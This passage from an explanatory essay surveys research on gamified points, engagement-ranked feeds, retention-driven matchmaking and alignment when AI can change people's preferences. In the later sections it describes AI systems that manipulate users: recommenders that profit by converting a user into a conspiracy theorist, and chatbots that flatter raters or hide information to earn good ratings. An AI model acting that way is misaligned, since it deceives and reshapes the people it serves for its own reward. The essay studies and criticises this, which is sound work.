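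Of the people with calculated incentives, 85.2% finished all their assignments, compared with 56.1% of the others. Equal points didn't help, as 53.6% of people finished with them and 58.6% with a plain list. Virtual dollars did somewhat better than calculated points (92.3% against 78.6%), but each group had fewer than thirty people, so this could be chance. Most of the benefit came at the beginning. Calculated incentives raised the share of people who completed a first assignment from about 60% to 87%, and nearly everyone who completed one finished the rest, with or without incentives. This fits the report example, where Ruth's whole problem is the unpleasant first step.

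Harder tasks scored more, so simply awarding points for length might have worked as well. The fourth experiment tested this with two projects of about equal effort, one worth $20 and the other $1. Points for length did not distinguish the projects, and 41.9% of the people who received them spent time on the $1 project, compared with 32.6% of those without points. The calculated points were negative for the $1 project, and only 11.1% of the people who received them worked on it. Completion of the $20 project did not differ significantly between the groups, so the clear benefit of the calculated points was that people wasted less effort.

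The researchers also asked people how free they had felt and whether the website had seemed to manipulate them. The group with calculated points gave the most favourable median ratings on both questions, but the differences were not significant and only about fifty people answered. This is weak evidence against the fear that points feel like an intrusion. It does not rule out an influence that people fail to notice, like that of the slanted writing assistant in Jakesch's experiment.

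In all of this work the experimenters chose the goal and set its value. Stojcheski and colleagues adapted the method to people's own to-do lists. The difficulty was computing power, because each task is either done or not done, so a list of 20 tasks has 2²⁰ possible states, just over a million. To reduce that number, they solve the goals separately from the tasks within each goal. If the 20 tasks belong to four goals of five tasks each, the program needs to consider only 2⁴ + 4 × 2⁵ = 144 states. Users enter the value of each goal and the time they expect each task to take, and the program lengthens their time estimates by 39%, because people tend to underestimate how long tasks will take.

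### Habits and concentration

Ruth's problem is closer to forming a habit than to finishing a report. Lieder and colleagues built a chatbot for people who wanted to drink water at a particular moment each day, for example with the first bite of lunch. Their model gives the habit a strength s between 0 and 1. Each success moves s a tenth of the way towards 1, and each lapse reduces it by a tenth. The effort of drinking is 1 − s, so it shrinks as the habit grows. A success earns 13 × (1 − s) points, rounded. Someone who had drunk water at the chosen moment on two of the previous seven days would start with a strength of 2/7, earn 9 points for a success and lose 4 for a lapse.

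Under this scheme, a person earns fewer points for doing the right thing as they need the reward less, while a streak becomes more valuable the longer it lasts. The scheme resembles a streak in one way, since a lapse loses the person more points once the habit is strong. But a lapse reduces the strength of the habit by a tenth, whereas it would reset Ruth's streak to zero.

The main analysis covered 118 people. Over the 21-day programme, those who received points reported drinking as planned on an average of 14.71 days. Both comparison groups averaged 11.64 days, although one received reminders and praise. In the weeks afterwards, the groups no longer differed. All three had gone from roughly two days a week before the study to about five, and reported similar habit strength.

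The points seem to have helped while people were receiving them. The study found no sign of a lasting advantage, but it was too small to rule one out. It did not compare the calculated points with a streak or a flat award, so nobody knows how much the calculation contributed. The chatbot also relied on what users told it, and the points may have encouraged some false "yes" answers in the group that could earn them. The shaping theorem does not cover this case, because the model has no action for saying "yes" without drinking.

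Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work*, studied goals closer to those people choose themselves. Participants told a desktop app what they meant to work on and which programs they needed. The app deducted 2.5 points when they switched to any other program and a further 1.3 every seven seconds until they returned. Returning earned 1 point, so getting distracted on purpose to collect it would lose at least 1.5 points overall.

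People who got this feedback averaged a focus score of about 300, against 126 for those who used the app without it, which is a large effect (1.20 standard deviations). They also felt more motivated and better able to resist temptation. However, the score came from the same events that the app rewarded, and the control group got no feedback of any kind, so a plain reminder might have achieved much of this. At the start, participants had also set themselves a longer-term goal, such as finishing a paper, which was presumably why they wanted to concentrate. The feedback group made no more progress towards that goal than the control group, though twelve days may be too short for progress on a paper to show. General self-control did not improve significantly either. Of the 235 people recruited, 127 supplied complete data, but most of the dropouts left before using the app.

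*Gamification Box* (Ozaslan, Sadraddini and Marti, November 2026) describes software that uses no points. It automatically switches between work and rewards that the user already likes, such as videos. In an experiment, 118 people memorised nonsense syllables for three one-minute sessions. In the breaks, one group watched videos of their choice and the other watched a public service advertisement. The first group enjoyed the task more (3.90 against 3.45 on a five-point scale), but the groups did equally well on recall and recognition. Part of the extra enjoyment may have come from watching something better than an advertisement. Rewards of this kind would give Ruth no new number to care about, which is an advantage, but the experiment gives no reason to expect better results from them.

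### What the calculation leaves out

Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that optimal points require perfect knowledge of a person's circumstances and preferences. They could come close to this in the laboratory because the goal was a payment they had set. An app for Ruth would need to assign values to being fit, an evening on the sofa and a hill walk with her daughter. Stojcheski and colleagues ask users for the value of their goals, but they set the value of leisure arbitrarily at a small positive number and leave a better estimate to future work. This choice matters a great deal because the lower the value of leisure, the more often the program will recommend that she work.

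Suppose the app has entered 30 for Ruth's report, but her manager will ignore it, so it is worth only 12 to her. She should watch the video, since the report would bring her only 2. The app still awards +10 for starting the report and −20 for the video, so if Ruth looks one step ahead, she begins the report. If she added up all the rewards and points to the end of the evening, she would get −18 for the report and −15 for the video and would choose correctly. The theorem therefore guarantees that the app's mistakes won't mislead a person who plans ahead, but that person had little need of the app. Someone who relies on the app's totals is pursuing whatever reward function the designer entered. *medR* (2026), a paper on using the same theorem for medical treatment, states that the guarantee generally assumes the original reward already defines ideal behaviour.

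Having Ruth supply the numbers herself would give her some control, and she could change them when they produced silly advice. It would also require her to assign numbers to aims she may still be working out. If she came to treat the app's totals as the point of exercising, a case of value capture, the theorem would not reveal the change, because it takes her rewards as fixed. It also doesn't cover her ability to manage without help. Lieder's group notes that people adapt how far they plan ahead to their surroundings, so those who get used to calculated points might plan less when the points are gone. A preliminary follow-up found no sign of this within the same task, but the researchers have not tested whether it happens in other settings.

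The formula also works for any reward function, including someone else's. If an operator entered subscription renewals in place of Ruth's fitness, the points would lead even a short-sighted user, step by step, towards renewing.

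## Feeds and games arranged to hold attention

Each time Ruth opens the video feed in her fitness app, the software scores the available clips by predicting how she will respond to them, then puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. The app's operator decides which responses count toward the score. Platforms that earn money from attention mostly count engagement, meaning measured use such as watch time, likes, comments and return visits.

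### How software ranks a feed

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the ranking system of one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. When a user asks for more videos, the system first narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It then predicts how long she would watch each one and whether she would like or share it. The predictions depend on the video, the circumstances (such as the time of day) and an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises her past behaviour. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight that reflects the company's business goals, adds up the results for each video and sends the 10 to 20 videos with the highest totals to her phone.

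With three kinds of response, a simple version of the score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃,

where each p is the predicted probability of a response and each w is its weight. Suppose Ruth's feed gives a weight of 1 to finishing a video, 2 to liking it and 10 to commenting on it.

| Video | Finish | Like | Comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel about a runner accused of cheating | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.48 |
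| Hill walk near her home | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Exercises for sore knees | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

A video of a quarrel comes first in Ruth's feed, mainly because people argue about it in the comments. She watches it to the end, adds an irritated comment and goes to bed late, wishing she had skipped it. The system records that she finished the video and commented, but not that she regretted watching it. After the operator retrains it on the latest data, it predicts that she is more likely to finish and comment on similar videos, so it shows her more of them.

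The operator could add a fourth prediction, the probability that Ruth would later call the video worth her time. With a weight of 2 and probabilities of 0.1 for the quarrel, 0.8 for the hill walk and 0.7 for the exercises, the scores would become 1.68, 2.39 and 2.00, and the quarrel would come last. So an operator using this method doesn't have to rank by engagement. But users answer few surveys, so the system has much less data for predicting their considered opinions than their clicks.

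Retraining can also magnify small differences over time. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* reports a 2025 controlled experiment on this feedback loop. In the experiment, rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together pushed audiences further apart and towards more extreme material.

### Why people watch things they don't want

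Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform could make the same mistake while trying to make its users happy, so greed need not be the cause. They compare such a platform to a kind host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest hoped someone would take the bowl away.

The model divides a user into an impulsive side, which reacts to the item in front of her, and a planning side, which decides whether to open the app at all. An average item is worth v̄ to the planning side, and the time it takes would be worth W spent on something else. After each item, there is a probability q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. But each item also has a probability p, called the content's moreishness, of catching her impulsive side, and then she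 watches the next one without deciding to.

On average she wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v̄ − W from each. She then stays for another p/(1 − p) items and loses W on each. Therefore

expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't visit. Suppose v̄ is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that she wants five videos.

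| Moreishness p | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none (a visit would last 14) | none (a visit would cost her 4) |

As the videos become more moreish, her visits double in length and her benefit falls to zero. If they become even more moreish, she quits altogether. An operator who sees only the middle column would think the feed was improving until she suddenly left. Suppose the operator had instead kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.9 by finding videos that held her real interest for longer. She would also have watched ten videos, but with a benefit of 10, so the operator can't distinguish the two cases by session length alone.

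In the model, making the feed somewhat more moreish can help her if the more moreish videos are also better, though a platform that maximises engagement will still go too far. The model also defines her benefit by what her planning side wants, which is more doubtful. That definition resembles Frankfurt's idea of the desire a person wants to act on, but people's plans can be mistaken too. Someone might resolve to watch only lectures and later be glad that a comedy interrupted them, and the model can't represent that.

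Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, show why a platform can't solve the problem by recommending only worthwhile things. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched, then finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. In their model, each option has an enrichment value and a temptation value, and people choose by a weighted average of the two.

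Suppose Ruth weights enrichment and temptation equally and picks whatever has the highest average. A documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 1 scores 4.5, and a drama with 5 and 6 scores 5.5. If her alternative is another app with enrichment 2 and temptation 8, which scores 5, a platform that offers only the documentary loses her to that app. She then gets an enrichment of 2 instead of the 5 she would have got from the drama. If her alternative is revising for an exam, with enrichment 9 and temptation 1, that also scores 5, so the drama draws her away from something better. The platform would then help her most by recommending nothing, or the documentary, which she'd ignore. Few businesses would want to do that. The paper's tests of the method used simulated users and a set of film ratings, not a live service.

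### What people say they want from a feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted in a feed (their stated preferences) with what their behaviour suggested they wanted (their revealed preferences). Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and respond as they usually would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but showed no such preference while scrolling.

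In interviews, 20 of these people arranged a news feed for one of three invented characters. Their feeds resembled a feed ranked by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. The feeds they arranged were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, which is some evidence against the fear that people would choose only views they agree with.

The researchers deliberately left out the four people who showed no gap, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the gap is. The test may also have exaggerated it, since the researchers told people to scroll instinctively but gave them a reason to reflect when they spent the coins. Some may have given coins to news they felt they ought to want. Still, one participant's experience illustrates the practical problem. After liking one conspiracy theory post, they received a flood of similar ones.

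Anwar and colleagues describe a study of real feeds with a similar result, in which Smitha Milli and co-workers compared political tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking with tweets chosen by users' stated preferences. The tweets chosen by stated preferences left people more satisfied and with fewer negative emotions. Software can also rank by general values, which avoids asking people about every post. For *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers collected tweets from the engagement feeds of 141 people and reordered them by values that users might choose for themselves.

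### The sleep reminders

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied ran a campaign encouraging users to go to sleep. It had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. The company randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the videos' ranking scores for each of these users until one appeared in their feed.

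The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with a control group of the same size. During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. These averages include many people who never saw a reminder, since only 18.5% of the treated group did, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Night use stayed between 3.6% and 6.9% higher for eight weeks after the campaign, and total use stayed nearly 1% higher for six.

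Luo and colleagues think the ranking system learned from the reminders in a way that worked against getting people to sleep. It had probably underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. Because it rarely showed them celebrity videos, ordinary use never produced enough evidence to change its predictions. The bonus put a celebrity in their feed, some of them responded, and retraining on those responses brought them more videos on related subjects. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration.

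Several results support this explanation. After the campaign, the treated users' feeds shifted towards subjects that celebrity fans already tended to watch, such as games, anime and sport. Live streams, which the experiment's ranking system did not control, gained no viewers, so the celebrities probably hadn't just made people fonder of the platform. The campaign also made no difference to people who never opened the app at night.

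The support is weaker elsewhere. The researchers inferred the retraining from changes in the feeds. They expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The researchers also accept that they can't fully rule out an advertising effect, in which the reminders gave people a taste for celebrity videos.

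They also did not measure anyone's sleep or well-being. They describe the outcome as a better match between users and videos, and some users may well have enjoyed their nights more. In Kleinberg's model, longer visits could mean either that people found more they wanted or that they found it harder to stop. I suspect that someone who meant to be asleep at one and was still watching at three found it harder to stop, but usage figures can't show which explanation is right.

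### From watching to doing

A feed can affect what people pursue as well as how long they watch. Ruth's wish to run a marathon, for example, began with what happened to be in her feed. In the eight weeks after the sleep campaign, the share of recommended videos that were about games was about 4% larger for treated users than for the control group, and the share about books was about 2% smaller. These differences are small, since games made up only about one video in 25 to begin with, and nobody checked whether anyone read less.

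Likes have a more direct effect on people who post. A like feeds into the ranking, and the person who posted also sees it as a score. Suppose Ruth's photo from a five-kilometre race gets 90 likes and her photo from a hill walk with her daughter gets four. If she wants people to see her next post, she has a reason to enter another race instead of going for another walk. A follower count adds a total with no upper limit and no set end. The weight an operator gives comments could therefore influence how she spends her Saturdays, even though the operator never suggested a goal to her.

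People adapt to rankings, sometimes for good reasons. In a survey reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 of 100 people had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided engaging with it, to influence what others would see. Readers on TikTok have organised to promote marginalised authors in this way. These users influence the software as well as being influenced by it, though their likes are then weaker evidence of their own tastes. The survey didn't cover whether the likes people receive change what they do offline, which is the effect that matters for Ruth.

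Streaks can work for or against a person's goal, depending on what she would otherwise be doing. According to Anwar and colleagues, Duolingo's creator, Luis von Ahn, says learning has to be as addictive as social media because it competes with the other apps on people's phones. He acknowledges a trade-off between teaching people and keeping them on the app. A learner who wants to speak Portuguese with her grandmother benefits if her streak gets her to do a lesson instead of scrolling, but loses out if it gets her to cut short a call with her grandmother to do the easiest lesson before midnight.

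### Opponents chosen to keep people playing

Operators of online games can also hold players' attention by choosing their opponents. Most matchmaking systems pair people of similar skill, on the assumption that players want a fair contest. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) proposed choosing opponents to minimize the number of players who stopped playing. Several of them worked for the game company Electronic Arts, and they found that in one of its games, a player's risk of stopping for a week depended on their last three results.

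| Last three results | Stopped for seven days |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | about 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

If c(i, j) is the risk that player i stops after facing player j, the system picks the set of pairs with the smallest total of

c(i, j) + c(j, i).

The system estimates each player's risk by averaging the risks after a win, a loss and a draw, weighted by how likely each result is given the players' skills. Suppose Anna has just lost twice and Ben has just won twice. Leaving out draws, their combined risk is about 7.6% if Anna wins (2.7% for her and 4.9% for Ben) and 8.8% if Ben wins (5.1% for her and 3.7% for Ben). The combined risk is therefore lower if the system can match Anna with someone who has just won twice but whom she is likely to beat.

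The researchers tested their matchmaking method only in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. When at least 200 players were waiting, the method kept an average of 0.7% more of them per round than matching by skill. With 100 waiting, it kept slightly fewer. The researchers noted that an operator could use the same method to maximise playing time or spending.

More recent work reports larger gains, though again from a model. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, by Mingliu Chen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei, estimates that the best matchmaking policy would raise engagement by 4% to 6% over skill-based matching. The analysis covered 5.4 million matches on the chess site Lichess, according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026). In the simplest version of the model, the policy pairs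 strong players who are one loss away from quitting with weak players who aren't yet at risk, so that the strong players win and keep playing.

Tests in live games have given more support to fair matchmaking. GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* describes a 2024 experiment in which the publisher Activision loosened skill matching for half the players of one game. Return rates fell for 90% of players. Activision had an interest in defending its system, but *CUPID* (2024) also found, in a live test of a team battle game, that designing for fairer matches increased engagement. Its successor, *CHAMP* (2026), reduced the number of one-sided games in a trial with tens of millions of players. Players still disagree about what they want. Kotzer's *Modern Warfare Director Says 'Perfect' Matchmaking A Pipe Dream* (2026) reports that the multiplayer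 director of the latest Call of Duty doubts that any system could satisfy everyone.

If fair matches are also the most engaging ones, players have little to complain about. The problem is that players can't tell by playing when the two differ. Anna read the rules before she took on the goal of winning, but she couldn't have learned from them that the operator may choose an opponent for her to beat because she seems about to leave. A tennis coach might do something similar to restore a pupil's confidence, and the pupil might thank him for it later. Anna's win would probably mean less to her if she knew why she'd got it, so the influence may well fail Christman's test. An operator could avoid this by telling players how it pairs them, though that might spoil the effect.

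Services that match people with each other may also have to choose between keeping users and making as many matches as possible. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) reports tests in which a method designed to retain users kept more of them than one designed to maximize matches, but made only about 70% as many matches. Designing for retention needn't be sinister, since it can mean giving fewer matches to popular users and more to people who would otherwise get none.

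### The case for ranked feeds

A platform with billions of videos has to choose which ones to show. A feed in order of date would favour whoever posts most often, and a bestseller list would show everyone the same things. Ranking can also help people find what they like. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. Some subscribers kept the initial ranking system, while the others received every improvement Netflix made during the experiment. The improvements led people to watch more and shifted their viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

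One would expect this move away from the hits if people were finding titles that suited them better. The extra viewing is harder to interpret. Netflix employed all the authors, who assume in their model that people play a newly recommended title only if they prefer it to doing something else. They therefore treat more viewing as a sign that people are better off, the inference that Kleinberg and colleagues reject.

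Other research has tried to estimate the benefit itself. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues on consumer surplus, the value people get from things beyond what they pay. Personalised rankings produced substantially more surplus than showing everyone the same bestsellers, although some people gained much more than others. This is better evidence for ranking than viewing hours are, but it supports personalisation in general, not maximising engagement.

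People also choose to come back, often several times a day, and it seems patronising to tell them that they are all mistaken. Kleinberg's model partly supports this argument. The planning side decides whether to visit, so someone who keeps returning must expect her visits to be at least as good as the alternative. But they may be hardly any better. In the example above, she still returns when nine videos leave her with a benefit of only 1, and the feed that keeps her longest gives her no benefit at all. This reasoning also applies only if she opened the app on purpose, and many people reach for their phones without thinking. Others return because their friends are there, including some who wish the platform didn't exist. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier, which suggests that they had benefited little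 from it.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested a concern operators might raise, that ranking feeds differently would lose them too much engagement. The experiment covered 9,386 social media users, recruited in 2024. Some kept their platform's usual ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. According to the paper's title, the experiment reduced polarisation without sacrificing engagement. It also had significant effects on positive experiences and active time, but not on the other main outcomes, which included mental health.

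## Systems that do better by changing what people want

A feed that ranks each video by the user's predicted next response can do better only by predicting that response more accurately. If the operator instead trains it to maximise her responses over weeks or months, it can also do better by making her easier to please.

Suppose Ruth likes four in ten of the videos her fitness app picks, because her tastes are varied and hard to predict. Gossip videos about runners are plentiful, and someone with a taste for them would like nine in ten. Ruth doesn't have that taste yet, so she likes only two of the first twenty gossip videos instead of the usual eight. But if those twenty videos give her the taste, the app makes up the six lost likes within the next twelve videos and stays ahead afterwards. Nobody at the company has to plan this, since software that learns by trial and error repeats whatever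 sequence led to more likes. When a system's actions change what a person wants, the change is called a preference shift. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), researchers had formally described the incentive for recommender systems to cause such shifts by 2022.

### A model in which preferences can move

The method for calculating points treated a person's reward function as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets it depend on her state of mind, θ (theta), which the AI's actions can change along with the outside world. θ covers anything that affects how she rates things, including her beliefs, moods and desires. By the paper's definition, an AI influences her if θ develops differently from how it would have if the AI had done nothing.

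Their simplest example is about Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing a theory makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and a step without one turns him back. The ordinary Bob rates a theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. The converted Bob rates a theory at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them has a total of

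R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + R(a₃; θ₃),

where each a is an action and R is Bob's rating of it in his state of mind at that step.

| Steps | Total if it always shows theories | Total if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

From three steps on, the system does best by converting him. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, use roughly this kind of total, with clicks or watch time instead of ratings.

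Someone could defend the total by saying that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up well-being over time and compare the two Bobs' ratings on one scale, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. The ordinary Bob could protect himself by exaggerating his ratings. Over three steps, any rating below −170 for the first theory would stop the system from converting him, and over ten steps the rating would need to be below −800. But the converted Bob could then exaggerate too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

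Another case is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people would want the AI to step in. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates nudges at 100, including nudges on future evenings when she'll be tired and won't want them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that if the AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no formula that uses only the ratings and how they change can give the right answer in both cases.

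### Keeping people as they were

One possible fix is to score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts as the ordinary Bob, converting him now totals −300 over three steps, so the system leaves him alone. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system does best by showing him theories indefinitely. If a friend talked him out of his beliefs, the system would do best by drawing him back in, because it would still be using his old ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for new ratings every few months wouldn't necessarily help, since someone the system has kept in the same state of mind will probably give the same answers.

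Something similar could happen when developers first model what a person approves of and then train an AI to maximise the predicted approval. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns Charlie's preferences while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Ruth could have the same trouble with an app that fixed her aims on the day she installed it, when all she knew was that the stairs left her out of breath.

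### The reluctant poet

Scoring by a person's starting preferences can also lead an AI to change those preferences. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he will hate it and rate each step at −10. The AI should still make him a poet and keep him one if it is scored by his original preferences, however miserable he is.

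Carroll and colleagues consider this a bad result. Deferring to the later Derek would mean leaving him on his present path, so he would never attempt what he most wanted to do. His ambition didn't rest on a prediction that poetry would make him happy, so his later unhappiness doesn't show that he was wrong to have it. The later Derek, who hates poetry, will exist only if the AI acts.

The example adapts one from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which nobody pushes anyone to change what they want. Between the ages of 7 and 24, what Parfit most wanted was to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and thinks most people would find that hard to believe. But if he can ignore a desire because it is past, it is harder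 to explain why he should give full weight to a desire he will have only in the future, since he doesn't have that one now either.

Parfit does give the present self priority in one kind of case. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man can't rationally give equal weight to values he now thinks worthless. If he thought his later values would be wiser, he would in effect hold them already. This tells a person how to decide today, but it is less useful to software that will serve Ruth for twenty years, because she can claim the same priority for her current values on every day of those years. Adding up her ratings from all those days brings back the total that led to Bob's conversion.

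### Eight definitions of alignment

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it acts as people want it to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight precise definitions of alignment for cases where what people want can change.

| Definition | Whose ratings count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converting Bob pays from three steps |
| Final reward | Those of the person she ends up as | Converting Bob pays even over one step |
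| Initial reward | Those of the person she was at the start | It locks Bob in if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have given at each step without the AI | It still pushes Derek, and gives no credit for helping her improve on how she would have developed |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, provided that her preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Diana never gets a nudge |
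| Myopic reward | Her current ones, for the next step only | It can favour clickbait, and keeps an already converted Bob as he is |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the AI may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind she could reach | It often permits only inaction |

Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering them or hiding information. ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) allows the AI to act only if every possible version of the person would rate the outcome at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for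 another. With the ratings in the example, ParetoUD doesn't allow the AI to act at all. It would allow nudges if tired Diana grumbled about them but still preferred a month with them to a month without.

The two most cautious definitions, ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward, work well in the Bob, Derek and clickbait cases because doing nothing, or showing ordinary news, is a good choice in all three. But people use a tutor, therapist or trainer partly to change how they think and what they do. The operator of such a service has to decide which changes count as good, and none of the eight definitions can determine that.

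### Planning less far ahead

Shortening the planning horizon, the number of steps over which a system maximises reward, rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon. It also removes the incentive for some quicker influence, because there are too few later steps to make up for the initial loss. Converting Bob loses the system 110 in the first step, compared with leaving him alone, and gains it 90 in each later one, so it needs two more steps to come out ahead. Even if the first loss were 9,000, converting him would yield more reward once the system planned a little more than a hundred steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who can change only once. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, then for any long enough horizon, maximising real-time reward means changing her.

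But a short horizon also leaves out the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today, but it disillusions users with the feed's recommendations, which lowers their ratings later. A system that optimizes only the next step always serves clickbait to a user who still trusts the feed, while a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. No horizon prevents every kind of influence, though an operator can choose one that prevents a particular kind.

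### A proposal to govern how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) consider influence on people's preferences unavoidable and often welcome. They object to ParetoUD because inaction always satisfies it, so it would often recommend inaction. They would instead let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within five limits on how it changes her.

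They divide a person's preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and broad values. The inner coherence condition limits how much conflict a system may allow between these layers. Ruth's app would cause such conflict if it got her chasing points at the expense of walks with her daughter. Reflective endorsement requires that when she looks back at the end, she doesn't wish things had gone differently. Bounded influence limits how far her preferences may move from what they would have been under some baseline. Epistemic integrity forbids the app from making her factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what she wants. The last condition, empowerment, requires the app to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, instead of committing her to its best guess.

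Epistemic integrity can distinguish Bob from Diana, which the ratings alone could not. If the theories are false, they make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to go running needn't tell Diana anything untrue. But epistemic integrity wouldn't protect Ruth from acquiring a taste for gossip, because a taste needn't rest on a mistake. Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect her either, since it relies on her opinion once she has the taste, and the converted Bob would likewise approve of his conversion. Inner coherence could also fail to protect her, because an app could reduce the conflict between her wants and her values by weakening her values, much as an assistant could soothe a user's worries about her health instead of helping her eat better.

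A great deal therefore depends on bounded influence. If d(t) is the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the app and under the baseline, the condition is

d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T) ≤ B, and d(t) ≤ δ at every t.

Kanwal and Tran describe δ as limiting the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, so Ruth's preferences could move by the full δ overnight. The sum also penalises lasting changes. If the app makes Ruth keener on hill walking and the gap stays at 0.1 every week, a budget of 2 runs out after twenty weeks, even if she is delighted with the change.

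The baseline matters even more. A training app that turned Diana into a regular runner might exceed the limit when compared with having no app, but have almost no measured effect when compared with a good human trainer. Kanwal and Tran accept that the baseline depends on context and suggest comparing with a human tutor in education. They also accept that comparing with no intervention gives the wrong answer when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. But then someone has to judge which paths are bad, which Carroll and colleagues could not avoid either.

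### Can anyone measure it?

Factual error is probably the easiest of these things to measure, at least when people make forecasts. Kanwal and Tran suggest the Brier score, which squares the difference between a forecast and what happened. If Ruth gives herself a 10% chance of injury while training for a marathon and then hurts her knee, her score is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. If she had said 60%, her score would have been 0.16. An operator could average these scores over many users to see whether the app was making them worse at judging their own risks.

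An operator could also estimate average influence by giving the app to a random half of a group and, months later, comparing what the two halves say they want. But shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If the app made half its users keener on racing and the other half less keen by the same amount, their average would match that of the people without the app.

Behaviour is ambiguous as well. The lasting feed changes that Luo and colleagues found after the sleep campaign don't prove that people's tastes changed, because they may reflect interests people already had. Behaviour can also change as people discover their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) models a perfectly rational consumer who is learning what she likes, and whose preferences can therefore seem shifting and inconsistent. She learns most when she tries things one at a time. If every running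 video Ruth saw were set in the mountains, neither she nor the operator could tell whether she liked the running or the scenery.

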